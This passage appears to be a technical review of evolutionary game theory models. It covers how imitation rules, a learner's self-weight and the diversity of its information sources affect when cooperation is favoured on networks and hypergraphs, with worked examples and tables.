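Both payoff differences depend on how similar nearby individuals become through imitation alone, before payoffs have any effect. Wang and colleagues calculate this similarity from random walks on the network, and in particular from the chance that a walk ends where it began. That chance is 1 for a walk of no steps, 0 for one step and 1/d for two steps. For the donation game, the two differences are then proportional to

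u₀ − u₁: −[b + (N − 1)c]

u₀ − u₂: b(N/d − 2) − c(N − 2).

The first difference is negative for any benefit and cost. A cooperator's direct neighbour always has at least one cooperator next to it and may itself be a defector who pays nothing, so on average it does better than the cooperator. The second difference is positive when b/c exceeds d(N − 2)/(N − 2d). Two neighbours of the same learner don't help each other through a direct link, so a cooperator in this competition can benefit from its own cooperating neighbours without giving its rival an equal advantage. When both expressions are divided by N and the population is very large, the cooperator is behind a direct neighbour by c and ahead of a rival two steps away by b/d − c. The term b/d is the benefit from the one extra cooperating neighbour that Ohtsuki and colleagues found, divided by d because payoffs here are averages.

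With N = 100, d = 6, b = 10 and c = 1, the first difference is −109 and the second is +48.7. Under equal weighting, if a learner consults two neighbours, these differences have weights of 0.67 and 0.4 and their weighted sum is −53, so selection opposes cooperation. If the learner consults all six, the weights are 0.29 and 0.86 and the sum is +11, so selection favours cooperation. Under pairwise comparison, g is 0 because the one consulted neighbour competes only with the learner, which leaves only the negative term. Changing the learner's weight on itself cannot make that term positive, so pairwise comparison never favours cooperation in the donation game on any regular network.

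The condition also explains why s does not affect the critical ratio when θ is 0. Only second-order competition remains, and s changes its strength but not its direction. With six neighbours, payoffs influence the outcome only 60 per cent as much when learners consult two neighbours as when they consult all six. At b/c = 10, selection therefore favours cooperation in both cases, but consulting all six gives cooperators a larger advantage in fixation probability, which the critical ratio does not show.

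### How much weight on oneself is too much

Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process*, derived the case s = d by a separate route, starting from death-birth updating and adding a weight for the learner. In their model the critical ratio is

(b/c)* = d(N − 2 + Nθ) / (N − 2d − Nθ),

which agrees with the formula of Wang and colleagues. In a very large population it becomes d(1 + θ)/(1 − θ), so a learner who gives itself half the weight needs three times the benefit required by one who ignores its own payoff.

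The denominator reaches zero at θ = 1 − 2d/N. As θ approaches this tipping point, the critical ratio grows without limit, and beyond it no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. With 100 individuals and six neighbours each, the tipping point is 0.88. The general formula gives about 0.81 for learners who consult only two of the six.

Wang and Szolnoki tested the prediction on square grids with four neighbours per player. Each run started with about half the players cooperating, and they averaged the final share of cooperators over 10,000 to a million runs. On a grid of 36 players, the predicted critical benefit-to-cost ratios are 4.9, 14.2 and 34.8 for self-weights of 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and the average share of cooperators rose above a half at about these values. At a self-weight of 0.8, which is past the tipping point of 0.78, a larger benefit reduced the share of cooperators. On a grid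 of 400 players, the tipping point is 0.98 and cooperation could succeed at all four weights, though at 0.8 it needed a benefit of about 40 times the cost.

The result also holds for other two-player prisoner's dilemmas, and for populations whose members learn from people other than those they play with. Lin and colleagues reach the same conclusion for hypergraphs, where using personal information makes a learner's sources less diverse and raises the critical value.

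All these results assume weak selection, and under stronger selection the effect of self-weight can reverse. Wang and Szolnoki cite many simulations in which a reluctance to change strategy helped cooperators considerably. They explain that cooperators advance slowly because they must first build protective clusters, while defectors can invade quickly. Reluctance slows both but hurts defectors more. In the model of Szolnoki and colleagues, learners hesitated to leave a local majority, and this slowdown also helped cooperators under fairly strong selection. The finding that learners should ignore their own payoff therefore applies to the weak-selection test and is a poor guide to the long-run share of cooperators under strong selection.

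### Group games

In the public goods version of the model, each individual again hosts a game for its neighbourhood, so groups have d + 1 members. A player's payoff depends on players two steps away, because they take part in the games that its neighbours host. The network's clustering, C, therefore affects the result, although it has no effect in the donation game on regular networks.

Wang and colleagues give the critical multiplication factor r* for networks that look the same from every position. It combines the results of the two kinds of competition. Cooperators win against their direct neighbours if r exceeds

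r₁ = (d + 1)(N − 1) / (N − d − 1),

and they win against rivals two steps away if r exceeds

r₂ = (d + 1)²(N − 2) / {[(d − 1)C + d + 3]N − 2(d + 1)²}.

If learners ignore their own payoff, r* equals r₂ for every s above 1. If they consult one neighbour and give any weight to themselves, r* equals r₁. In all other cases r* lies between r₁ and r₂, and moves towards r₂ as learners consult more neighbours or give less weight to themselves. More clustering lowers r₂ and leaves r₁ unchanged. In a clustered network, more of a cooperator's contributions go to neighbours who also belong to each other's groups, and these neighbours are likely to be cooperators too.

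On large grids r₂ is well below r₁, so the pattern is the same as in the donation game. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, calculate these values for learners who consult everybody, and for pairwise comparison:

| Square grid, very large population | Death-birth | Imitation | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 neighbours, groups of 5 | 3.57 | 3.95 | 5 |
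| 8 neighbours, groups of 9 | 5.79 | 6.23 | 9 |

Under pairwise comparison, r must exceed the group size, where the dilemma ends, so this rule again gives cooperators no help from the network.

Wang and Szolnoki describe self-weight as inertia and attribute its harm to the slower growth of clusters. In their simulations on a grid of 10,000 players, strong inertia left cooperators in small islands after 100 steps, with long boundaries where defectors could exploit them. But this explanation doesn't fit their result for pairwise comparison, where inertia also makes learners change less often but does not change the critical value. Inertia matters under imitation updating because it shifts weight from second-order to first-order competition. Pairwise comparison has only first-order competition, so inertia has no weight to shift.

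### When more information hurts

If r₂ is larger than r₁, everything reverses: consulting more neighbours raises r*, and giving more weight to oneself lowers it. Wang and colleagues find that this happens when clustering is below

C* = (d² + d + 2 − 2N) / [(N − 1)(d − 1)].

They simulated the public goods game on one regular network with C = 0.5 and another with C = 0, and obtained opposite effects of social information on the two. Their abstract reports the reversal as a property of networks with low clustering. However, clustering is a probability and can't be negative, while C* is negative whenever 2N exceeds d² + d + 2. In such a population, even a network without a single triangle is above the threshold, and the reversal cannot occur. The population has to be quite small for its number of links:

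| Neighbours per person | Reversal possible only if the population is below |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11 |
| 6 | 22 |
| 8 | 37 |
| 15 | 121 |

In a population of 10,000, everybody would need at least 141 neighbours.

For the simulations that show the reversal, Wang and colleagues refer to the settings of their donation game, which had 100 individuals and either six or 15 neighbours each. With six neighbours, C* is −156/495, or about −0.32, which rules out a reversal. With 15 it is 42/1386, or about 0.03, so a network with no clustering falls just below the threshold. The reported reversal at C = 0 therefore fits only the denser setting. For that setting, the formula gives these values of r*, in groups of 16:

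| What the learner uses | C = 0 | C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbour and itself, equally | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Two neighbours and itself, equally | 19.1 | 16.1 |
| All 15 neighbours and itself, equally | 19.4 | 13.1 |
| Two or more neighbours, own payoff ignored | 19.5 | 12.6 |

Without clustering (C = 0), the most and least favourable rules differ by about 3 per cent, compared with about a third when C is 0.5. Every value in the C = 0 column is above the group size of 16, so a player who contributes gets back more than they put in, even if no one else contributes, and the game is no longer a social dilemma.

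Every reversal the formula allows occurs at values of r above the group size, d + 1. The fraction (N − 1)/(N − d − 1) is always greater than 1, so r₁ is always greater than the group size. In a reversal, r* lies between r₁ and a higher r₂ or, if r₂ doesn't exist because its denominator is negative, above r₁. Selection can oppose contributors even though they profit, because the other members of the group receive the same return on each contribution without having made it, and in a small population those members are a large part of the competition. In this model, more social information never turns a favourable condition for cooperation into an unfavourable one when r is below the group size, which is when there is a dilemma to solve.

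The reversal corrects a claim by Wang and Szolnoki, who conclude that inertia always hinders cooperation in spatial public goods games. Their formula is the s = d case of the same model, and it gives the opposite result when clustering is below C*. The grids they study all have clustering above C*, so their numerical results are still correct.

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to sparse connections, which they say let defectors exploit cooperators through group games even inside a cluster. Cooperators would then do better to keep their strategy than to compete for new followers. This explanation fits their formula if "sparse" means that few of a person's neighbours are linked to each other, but not if it means that people have few links for the size of the population. If the unclustered network with 15 neighbours per person grows from 100 people to 200, and everybody still has 15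 neighbours and no triangles, the network becomes sparser in the second sense, but the reversal disappears.

Crowding seems a more likely cause. In the network of 100, each person has 15 neighbours, and each neighbour has 14 other neighbours. That makes 210 two-step routes to only 84 other people. The games hosted by a cooperator's neighbours therefore spread its contributions over much of the population, including the rivals it has to beat in second-order competition.

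## Measuring the diversity of a learner's sources

In Wang and colleagues' model, a learner draws its role models from a single pool of neighbours, so three coworkers count the same as a coworker, a cousin and a fellow singer. Lin and colleagues distinguish these cases by having the learner choose groups before people, and they measure the variety of its sources with a number, D. Their framework also has a version titled *Structure-aware imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (Lin, Zhou and Fang, 2026).

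### Choosing groups, then people

Everybody belongs to k groups of m people, and an individual's payoff is the average of what it earns in its k group games. A randomly chosen learner revises its strategy in three steps:

1. It picks s of its k groups at random.
2. It picks q of the other m − 1 members in each of those groups at random.
3. It copies one of these sq role models, with probability proportional to fitness.

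In this section, s is the number of groups, whereas in the previous section it was the number of neighbours a learner consults. That number is now s × q. The pair (s,q) identifies the rule.

The person from the first section belongs to a family, a choir and a work team, each with four members. Under (2,2), this person might pick the choir and the work team, and then two singers and two colleagues as role models. If the singers have payoffs of 3 and 1, the colleagues have payoffs of 2 and 0, and δ = 1, the learner copies the more successful singer with probability 0.64 and the more successful colleague with probability 0.24. The groups determine who the four role models can be, but the choice among those four depends only on their payoffs.

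Two familiar rules are special cases. Under (1,1), the learner copies the only person it consults, so payoffs have no influence. A learner who consults every member of every group follows death-birth updating, which is (3,3) for this person. The learner ignores its own payoff under all these rules.

### Counting pairs

Information diversity, D, is the probability that two randomly chosen pieces of a learner's social information come from different groups. If a learner has one piece of information from each of two singers and two colleagues, four of the six possible pairs combine a singer with a colleague, so D is 2/3.

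In general, sq role models form sq(sq − 1)/2 pairs. There are s(s − 1)/2 ways to choose two different groups, and each choice gives q × q pairs with one person from each group. Dividing the pairs that cross groups by all pairs gives

D = [q² × s(s − 1)/2] / [sq(sq − 1)/2] = (sq − q)/(sq − 1).

A shorter way to derive this result is to start with any one role model. Of the other sq − 1 role models, q − 1 are from the same group and sq − q are from other groups. D is the share of these sq − 1 that are from other groups.

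| Rule (s,q) | Role models | Pairs | Pairs across groups | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (2,3) | 6 | 15 | 9 | 0.60 |
| (2,2) | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| (3,2) | 6 | 15 | 12 | 0.80 |
| (4,2) | 8 | 28 | 24 | 0.86 |
| (5,3) | 15 | 105 | 90 | 0.86 |
| (2,1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (6,1) | 6 | 15 | 15 | 1 |

D does not measure the amount of information. Learners who follow (2,3), (3,2) and (6,1) all consult six people, but D rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 1 as they spread those six over more groups. Conversely, (4,2) and (5,3) both give 6/7, although the first involves eight role models and the second 15.

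Lin and colleagues arrived at their measure of diversity, D, while deriving the condition for cooperation to succeed, rather than defining it in advance. They found that s and q affect the result only through the fraction (sq − q)/(sq − 1), which they then recognised as a probability. In their model, therefore, two rules with the same D have the same critical value on the same network, and a higher D means a lower critical value. But because D comes from the mathematics of one model, it need not match what people ordinarily mean by diverse information.

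### More people, less diversity

Consulting more people from the same groups lowers D. With two groups, D is 1 for one person per group, 2/3 for two and 3/5 for three, and it approaches 1/2 as the number grows. When a learner consults one singer and one colleague, the only pair crosses groups. Consulting another singer and another colleague adds three pairs that cross groups and two that do not, so the share of crossing pairs falls to 2/3.

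Adding groups raises D, provided the learner consults more than one person in each. Going from (2,2) to (3,2), for example, raises D from 0.67 to 0.80. If the learner consults only one person per group, D is already at its maximum of 1 with two groups. D is 0 if the learner consults only one group, however many members it asks.

The rule (2,1) therefore reaches the maximum with just two role models. Lin and colleagues point out that information takes time, effort and money to gather, which makes a rule that needs so few role models attractive. But rules with the same D are guaranteed only to have the same critical value. In the pairwise model, consulting fewer neighbours weakened the influence of payoffs even where it left the critical ratio unchanged, and D does not measure such differences in strength.

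Death-birth updating does not reach the maximum D when groups have more than two members. For a person in six groups of four, D is 15/17, or 0.88, because some of the 18 role models belong to the same group. A learner who consulted a few of these 18 people at random, regardless of group, would have the same D on average, since every pair of neighbours would be equally likely. That is higher than the 0.80 of (3,2), so choosing groups first makes a learner's sources more diverse only if the learner then consults few enough people in each.

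### When learners use their own experience

Lin and colleagues also analyse a version in which the learner counts itself as one more role model. There are now sq + 1 pieces of information and sq(sq + 1)/2 pairs. The learner belongs to all the groups it has picked, so no pair that includes the learner counts as crossing groups. The number of crossing pairs stays the same while the total grows, and diversity becomes

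Dₚ = (sq − q)/(sq + 1),

where the subscript stands for personal information. For a learner who consults one singer and one colleague, only one of the three pairs now crosses groups, so diversity falls from 1 to 1/3.

| Rule (s,q) | Own payoff ignored (D) | Own payoff included (Dₚ) |
|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | 1 | 0.33 |
| (2,2) | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| (2,3) | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| (6,1) | 1 | 0.71 |
| (6,3) | 0.88 | 0.79 |

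Consulting more people per group no longer lowers the measure. Dₚ equals D multiplied by (sq − 1)/(sq + 1), the share of pairs that do not include the learner. Adding people from the same groups lowers D, but it also makes the learner a smaller part of its own sample, and the second effect is always at least as large. The pairs (4,2) and (5,3) also no longer tie, since their Dₚ values are 0.67 and 0.75, respectively.

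The advice to consult one person per group therefore holds only for learners who disregard their own payoff. Those who include it reach the highest Dₚ by consulting everyone, which is imitation updating. All the rules that use a single group, including pairwise comparison, have the lowest Dₚ, 0.

### The match with the pairwise model

When every group has two members, q can only be 1, and a learner consults as many neighbours as groups. The two meanings of s are then the same, so Lin and colleagues' result can be checked against Wang and colleagues'.

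For groups of two playing the donation game, Lin and colleagues' condition simplifies to

b/c > 1 + (k − 1)/D,

with Dₚ in place of D if the learner includes its own payoff. If it ignores its own payoff, D is 1 for every s above 1, and the condition becomes the familiar b/c > k. This is why the number of neighbours consulted made no difference to the critical ratio in the pairwise model. Each neighbour is on a separate link, so two neighbours always count as different sources.

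If the learner includes its own payoff, Dₚ is (s − 1)/(s + 1). Substituting this value gives

b/c > 1 + (k − 1)(s + 1)/(s − 1) = (ks + k − 2)/(s − 1).

Replacing k with d gives Wang and colleagues' critical ratio for very large populations and equal weights, which appeared earlier as d + 2(d − 1)/(s − 1). A learner with six neighbours who consults two of them has a Dₚ of 1/3 and a critical ratio of 16. If it consults all six, Dₚ rises to 5/7 and the ratio falls to 8. The exact ratios for 100 individuals were 20.2 and 9.1, which differ from these because D does not account for population size.

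The match extends to learners who give their own payoff any weight θ, provided each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two members' weights. Suppose a learner consults all six neighbours and gives its own payoff half the weight, leaving 1/12 for each neighbour. The 15 pairs of neighbours have a combined weight of 15/144, and the six pairs that include the learner have a combined weight of 6/24. This gives a weighted diversity of 5/17 and a critical ratio of 1 + 5 × 17/5 = 18. The general formula of Wang and colleagues gives the same value for a very large population.

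This agreement confirms that the two theories are consistent and that the finding about personal information can be stated in terms of diversity. The more distinctive idea, that the origin of social information matters and two peers from one group are worse than two from different groups, can only be tested with larger groups. On a network of pairs, a learner can never consult two peers from the same group, so only the learner's own payoff can lower diversity.

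### Simpson's index with groups in place of species

Ecologists have long used the same measure. Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, proposed measuring the concentration of a population by the probability that two randomly chosen individuals belong to the same group, typically the same species. If the groups' shares of the population are p₁, p₂ and so on, this probability is

λ = p₁² + p₂² + …

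The index λ falls from 1, when everyone is in one group, to 1 divided by the number of groups, when all groups are equally large. Ecologists often report 1 − λ instead, so that a higher value means more diversity.

Drawing two individuals from a small sample is slightly different, because the same individual cannot come up twice. For a sample of n individuals with n₁ in one group, n₂ in another and so on, Simpson estimated λ by

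[n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)].

He called this "almost obvious", since it divides the number of same-group pairs by the number of all pairs. If a learner consults q people in each of s groups, then n = sq and the fraction is (q − 1)/(sq − 1). Subtracting it from 1 gives (sq − q)/(sq − 1), which is D.

Diversity depends on q only because of the sampling correction, which is a technical detail in ecology. If one could draw the same role model twice, diversity would be 1 − 1/s however many people the learner consulted in each group. It would be 1/2 for both (2,1) and (2,3), and (6,1) would score higher than (2,1). The correction is appropriate here because each role model competes only with the others to be copied.

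Ecologists also use D for a different purpose, to estimate the diversity of a whole forest from a sample. Two animals are too few for this, because if they belong to different species the estimated diversity is 1, which would mean that no two animals in the forest share a species. A learner's role models are all the social information it uses, so D describes their diversity exactly, even when there are only two.

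Simpson's form can also describe uneven samples, which the (s,q) rule excludes. A learner who consults three colleagues and one singer has three same-group pairs out of six, which gives a diversity of 1/2, compared with 2/3 for two of each. Lin and colleagues derive their condition only for equal numbers from each group, so they have not shown that this natural extension predicts cooperation equally well.

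### When groups share members

People can belong to several groups, and those groups can share members. The reasoning behind D does not account for this overlap, which is absent from Simpson's classification because each animal belongs to only one species.

In a family firm where the same four people are both the family and the work team, a learner who consults one relative and one colleague has a D of 1, the maximum, although both come from the same three people. The learner also has a one-in-three chance of picking the same person twice. It then has only one role model and copies that person regardless of payoff, as under (1,1). The formula for D ignores this possibility because it assumes sq different role models.

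Even one shared member makes a large difference. Suppose the work team consists of the learner, Ana, Ben and Carl, and the choir of the learner, Ana, Eva and Finn. Under (2,1), the learner has nine equally likely ways to pick one person from each group:

| Picked from team and choir | Ways out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Ana twice | 1 |
| Ana and somebody who shares a group with her | 4 |
| Two people who share neither group | 4 |

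D is 1 in all nine cases. If a pair counted as diverse only when its members shared neither of the two groups, diversity would be 4/9. This stricter count would also be more consistent with Lin and colleagues' reason for excluding pairs that include the learner, which is that the learner belongs to all the groups it has picked. Ana belongs to both of these groups too.

D also leaves out groups that the learner doesn't belong to, so Ben and Eva would count as separate sources even if they were married or worked together in such a group.

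Other measures do capture shared membership. *Hyperedge Overlap drives Synchronizability of Systems with Higher-Order interactions* (2025) uses an index based on how many different people a person meets across all their groups. The index ranges from 0, when that number is as large as possible, to 1, when it is as small as possible. Someone in four groups of three can meet between four and eight people, and meeting six gives an overlap of 0.5. For any given (s,q) rule, D is the same in all these cases.

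Overlap is common enough to matter. *Hyperedge overlap drives explosive collective behaviors in systems with higher-order interactions* (2023) derives 31 networks of groups from five datasets on face-to-face contact. In the networks where people belong to an average of about six three-person groups, the index ranges from about 0.1 to 0.8.

Shared membership can also affect cooperation directly. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary game on any hypergraph*, studied five update rules and found that overlap between groups tends to help cooperators. *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* (2025) reports the same tendency. Two populations whose members follow the same (s,q) rule can therefore differ in how easily cooperation spreads, even though they have the same D. This is consistent with the work of Lin and colleagues, who use D only to rank update rules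 on a given network. They acknowledge that their derivation assumes little overlap in local neighbourhoods, and they leave a rigorous treatment of overlap to future work.

### Different sources, same behaviour

D depends on which groups a learner's sources come from, not on the strategies those sources use. A learner who consults six defectors from six different groups has a D of 1, even though it will defect whichever of them it copies. If a learner instead consults a cooperator and a defector from a single group, D is 0, although the learner could adopt either strategy.

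In Lin and colleagues' model, consulting several groups gives learners only a slightly wider view of the available strategies. Members of a group tend to become alike because they learn from one another, but this tendency is weak. Under weak selection, for people in six groups of four, a cooperator's three fellow group members include on average only 0.2 more cooperators than a defector's do. If half the population cooperates, the model's assumptions imply that two role models use different strategies 46.7 per cent of the time when they come from the same group and 49.8 per cent of the time when they come from different groups. This small difference is unlikely to be the main reason that D matters for cooperation.

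D also treats each role model as a source of information only about the group through which the learner found them. But a singer's payoff is an average over all the singer's groups, so it also reflects results in the singer's family and workplace. With six groups per person, five-sixths of a role model's payoff comes from groups other than the one where the learner found them. Even a learner who consults a single group, with a D of 0, therefore receives information about other groups. Gracia-Lázaro, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2014), in *Inter-groups information exchange drives Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, studied this kind of flow, in which group members respond to what a partner earns elsewhere. They found that it helped cooperation in several versions of the game.

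### Few other measures exist

Measures of the variety of a learner's sources are rare in evolutionary game theory, where the common term "diversity" usually refers to something else. For example, in *Diversity of neighborhoods promotes cooperation in evolutionary social dilemmas*, Ma, Lu and Shi (2017) study differences between the neighbours a player interacts with and the neighbours involved in replacing its strategy.

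Studies in this field also use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, but to measure the diversity of behaviour or opinion rather than of sources. *Learning, evolution and population dynamics* (2010) applies it to the offers that players choose, so it is zero when everybody makes the same offer. *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (2026) applies it to predictions, both within and between groups. In that model, individuals imitate others within their own group, so all of a learner's role models come from one source even when their opinions differ widely.

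Recent work on unequal learners also leaves out the variety of their sources. *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (2026) gives each individual its own mixture of personal and social information, and *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026) measures how unevenly information is spread across a population.

For learners who ignore their own payoff, the entropy of their sources' group labels would predict the critical value in Lin and colleagues' model less well than D does. If a learner consults equal numbers of people from s groups, this entropy is log₂ s bits, which is 1 bit for two groups and about 2.6 bits for six, however many people the learner consults in each. The entropy is therefore the same for (2,1) and (2,3), although their critical values differ, and higher for (6,1) than for (2,1), although their critical values are the same.

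## Why consulting different groups favours cooperation

When a learner consults a cooperator and a defector, the two compete to be copied. If all three belong to the same group, the cooperator and the defector have just received equal shares of the same pot, including part of what the cooperator contributed. If the two come from different groups, the cooperator's contribution to its group does not benefit the defector. This difference is the main reason cooperation can succeed on less generous terms in Lin and colleagues' model when learners consult more diverse sources.

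### What the argument assumes

Lin and colleagues assume weak selection and a very large population in which everybody belongs to k groups of m people and follows the same (s,q) rule. When payoffs have no influence, every (s,q) rule amounts to copying a random neighbour. Imitation therefore makes group members equally similar under all these rules, which differ only in the small bias that payoffs add.

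Lin and colleagues calculate the similarity by extending pair approximation from pairs to groups. They assume that any two groups share at most one person, and they ignore loops, in which a chain of groups leads back to its starting point. The probability that a fellow group member cooperates is then higher for a cooperator than for a defector by 1/[(k − 1)(m − 1)]. The difference is 1/15 when each person belongs to six groups of four.

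Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026) independently derived the same pattern in a more memorable form in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*. Across all but one of its groups, a cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating companion in total than a defector. With six groups of four, the five other groups contain 15 companions, and an average difference of 1/15 per companion adds up to one. This is the group version of the one extra cooperating neighbour that Ohtsuki and colleagues found on ordinary networks.

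### Rivals who share a pot

Suppose that each person belongs to six groups of four, that c = 1 and that r = 3.5. Each contribution then gives every member of the group 0.875, so the contributor loses 0.125 and the other three gain 0.875 each. A learner in the choir consults a cooperating singer and one defector. We can compare their total payoffs over six games, since dividing both totals by six would not change which is higher.

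In the five groups outside the choir, the cooperator loses 5 × 0.125 = 0.625 on its own contributions but gains 0.875 from its one extra cooperating companion. It therefore earns 0.25 more than the defector in these groups.

The result in the sixth group depends on where the learner found the defector. If the defector also sings in the choir, the cooperator and the defector receive equal shares of the choir's pot, but only the cooperator has contributed, putting in 1. The cooperator is therefore 1 behind in the choir and 0.75 behind overall.

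If the defector is a colleague from the work team, the cooperator loses only 0.125 on its contribution to the choir. But the other two singers are slightly more likely to cooperate than the colleague's other two teammates, which offsets 0.109 of this loss. The cooperator is therefore only 0.016 behind in this comparison, and 0.234 ahead overall.

The update rule determines how often each kind of contest takes place. Under (2,2), a third of the pairs come from the same group, and the cooperator's average advantage is about −0.75/3 + 0.234 × 2/3 = −0.09. Under (3,2), a fifth of the pairs do, and the average is about +0.04. Two members of the same group are slightly less likely to have different strategies, which changes these averages a little but not their signs. Selection therefore opposes cooperation under (2,2) but favours it under (3,2), even though the groups and the game are the same.

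### One number for the update rule

The general condition covers any game in which a player's payoff depends only on its own strategy and the number of companions who cooperate. Let a_j be the payoff of a cooperator with j cooperating companions, and b_j that of a defector with j cooperating companions. Selection favours cooperation if

Σ (ηF_j + G_j) × (a_j − b_{m−1−j}) > 0,

where the sum runs from j = 0 to j = m − 1. Each term compares a cooperator with j cooperating companions to a defector with j defecting companions, so both have the same number of companions of their own kind. At j = 0, each is the only one of its kind in its group. At j = m − 1, the comparison is between a group of cooperators and a group of defectors.

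The coefficients F_j and G_j depend on k, m and the starting share of the new strategy, but not on the payoffs or the update rule. F_j reflects how often a cooperator has j cooperating companions across all its groups. G_j reflects how often this happens in groups that also contain a defector, so it is zero at j = m − 1.

The update rule enters only through η (eta), which sets the weight of the F terms relative to the G terms:

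η = 1 + k(m − 1) / [(1/D − 1)(k − 1)(m − 1) + 1].

If D is 0, Lin and colleagues set η to 1, the limit of this formula. As D rises, η rises to a maximum of k(m − 1) + 1 at D = 1, which is 19 for six groups of four. A larger η reduces the relative influence of groups in which a cooperator and its rival share a pot.

For six groups of four, and a new strategy that starts out very rare, the combined weights ηF_j + G_j are as follows, scaled to add up to 1:

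| Companions of one's own kind (j) | No structure | D = 0 | D = 2/3 | D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.226 | 0.221 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.252 | 0.246 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.255 | 0.251 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.267 | 0.282 |

Peña, Wu and Traulsen (2016), in *Ordering structured populations in multiplayer cooperation games*, interpret such weights as effective probabilities of meeting j individuals of one's own kind. In this sense, higher diversity has the same effect as making cooperators meet more often, although nobody changes groups.

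Sheng and colleagues analyse death-birth updating, for which η equals k + 1, and give a condition for any game in groups of three. For people in six such groups, their three weights are in exactly the same proportions as those from Lin and colleagues' formula. Both derivations rely on the same kind of approximation, so their agreement checks the algebra but does not test the approximation.

### The threshold in the public goods game

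For the linear public goods game, the condition reduces to r > r*, where

r* = m/(kη) + m(k − 1)/k.

With k = 6 and m = 4, this is 0.67/η + 3.33. For (2,2), D is 2/3 and η is 1 + 18/8.5 = 3.12, so r* is 0.21 + 3.33, or about 3.55. The other rules give:

| Rule (s,q) | D | η | r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) or (1,3) | 0 | 1 | 4.00 |
| (2,3) | 0.60 | 2.64 | 3.59 |
| (2,2) | 0.67 | 3.12 | 3.55 |
| (3,2) | 0.80 | 4.79 | 3.47 |
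| (6,3), death-birth | 0.88 | 7 | 3.43 |
| (2,1) or (6,1) | 1 | 19 | 3.37 |

When learners consult a single group, the critical value r* equals the group size. The dilemma ends at that value, so population structure does not help cooperation. *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* reaches the same conclusion by a different method, for learners who pick a group at random and then favour its more successful members. By its formula, the critical value is above the group size on every hypergraph and close to the group size on large regular hypergraphs.

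The formula also limits how much diversity can achieve. The reduction relative to the group size is

1 − r*/m = (1/k)(1 − 1/η),

which is always less than 1/k. With six groups of four, the largest possible reduction is 15.8 per cent. The gain shrinks as people join more groups:

| Groups per person, each of four people | r* at D = 0 | r* at D = 1 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.29 | 43% |
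| 3 | 4 | 2.80 | 30% |
| 6 | 4 | 3.37 | 16% |
| 12 | 4 | 3.68 | 8% |
| 20 | 4 | 3.80 | 5% |

A cooperator that belongs to more groups makes more contributions, each at a loss, but its advantage in the groups it does not share with the learner is still only one extra companion. Sheng and colleagues also find that structure helps most when people belong to few groups. Their threshold for death-birth updating, mk/(k + 1), is the same as Lin and colleagues'.

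Even the best rule works only in fairly mild dilemmas. At r = 3.37, a contributor gets back 84 per cent of what it pays. For every unit that it loses after this return, the other three members together gain 16. In general, selection favours cooperation if this ratio of benefit to others and net cost exceeds

1 + (k − 1)(m − 1)/D,

which extends the earlier formula for groups of two. The required ratio is 16 at D = 1 and 23.5 at D = 2/3. It grows without limit as D approaches 0. Under death-birth updating it is 18, the number of people that a learner has as neighbours, so the old rule b/c > k survives if k counts neighbours and b is the total benefit to others.

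Although (2,1) has a higher D than death-birth updating, it lowers the critical value r* only from 3.43 to 3.37, or just under 2 per cent. Its main advantage is therefore that the learner consults two people instead of 18. If learners count themselves as role models, (2,1) has the higher critical value, at 3.76 compared with 3.48 for learners who consult everybody.

### Snowdrifts and minimum contributions

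In the linear game, each contribution adds the same amount to the pot. Lin and colleagues also study two games in which the value of cooperating depends on how many others cooperate.

In the multiplayer snowdrift game, one cooperator is enough to complete a group task, such as clearing a blocked road. Everyone then receives rc, and the cooperators split the cost c equally. With four people, r = 2 and c = 1, a lone cooperator gets 1 and each defector gets 2. If all four cooperate, each gets 1.75, and if nobody does, each gets 0. Unlike in the public goods game, a player whose companions all defect does better by cooperating.

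In the threshold public goods game, contributions pay off only if at least d people make them. Each cooperator then gets a share of the pot, and each defector gets the same share and also keeps its own c. If the group misses the threshold, everyone gets 0. With four people, d = 2, r = 2 and c = 1, two contributors produce a pot of 4, so they get 1 each and the two defectors get 2 each.

For six groups of four, with a threshold of two in the last game, the critical values of r are approximately:

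| Game | No structure | D = 0 | D = 2/3 | D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear public goods | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.55 | 3.37 |
| Snowdrift | 2.08 | 2.17 | 1.88 | 1.77 |
| Threshold | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.65 | 1.53 |

Lin and colleagues prove that more diverse sources lower the critical value in all three games for any k, m, d and starting share. The relative gain from D = 0 to D = 1 is larger in the snowdrift game (19 per cent) and the threshold game (21 per cent) than in the linear game.

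At D = 0, the snowdrift game needs a higher r than it would without structure, so dividing the population into groups makes cooperation harder. One cooperator secures the benefit for its whole group, so both individuals receive it in the comparisons at j = 0, 1 and 2 and differ only in the cost. The benefit makes a difference only at j = 3, where a group of cooperators produces it and a group of defectors does not. The higher r is needed because this comparison, as the table of weights shows, has a weight of only 0.237 at D = 0, compared with 0.250 without structure. At D = 2/3 its weight is 0.267, and structure helps cooperation again.

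Lin and colleagues present this reversal as evidence that network structure cannot be judged apart from the update rule. They say it occurs when diversity is relatively low. For six groups of four, their formula puts the crossover at a D of about 0.18. Every rule that uses at least two groups has a higher D, even when learners include their own payoff, so the harm occurs only when learners consult a single group.

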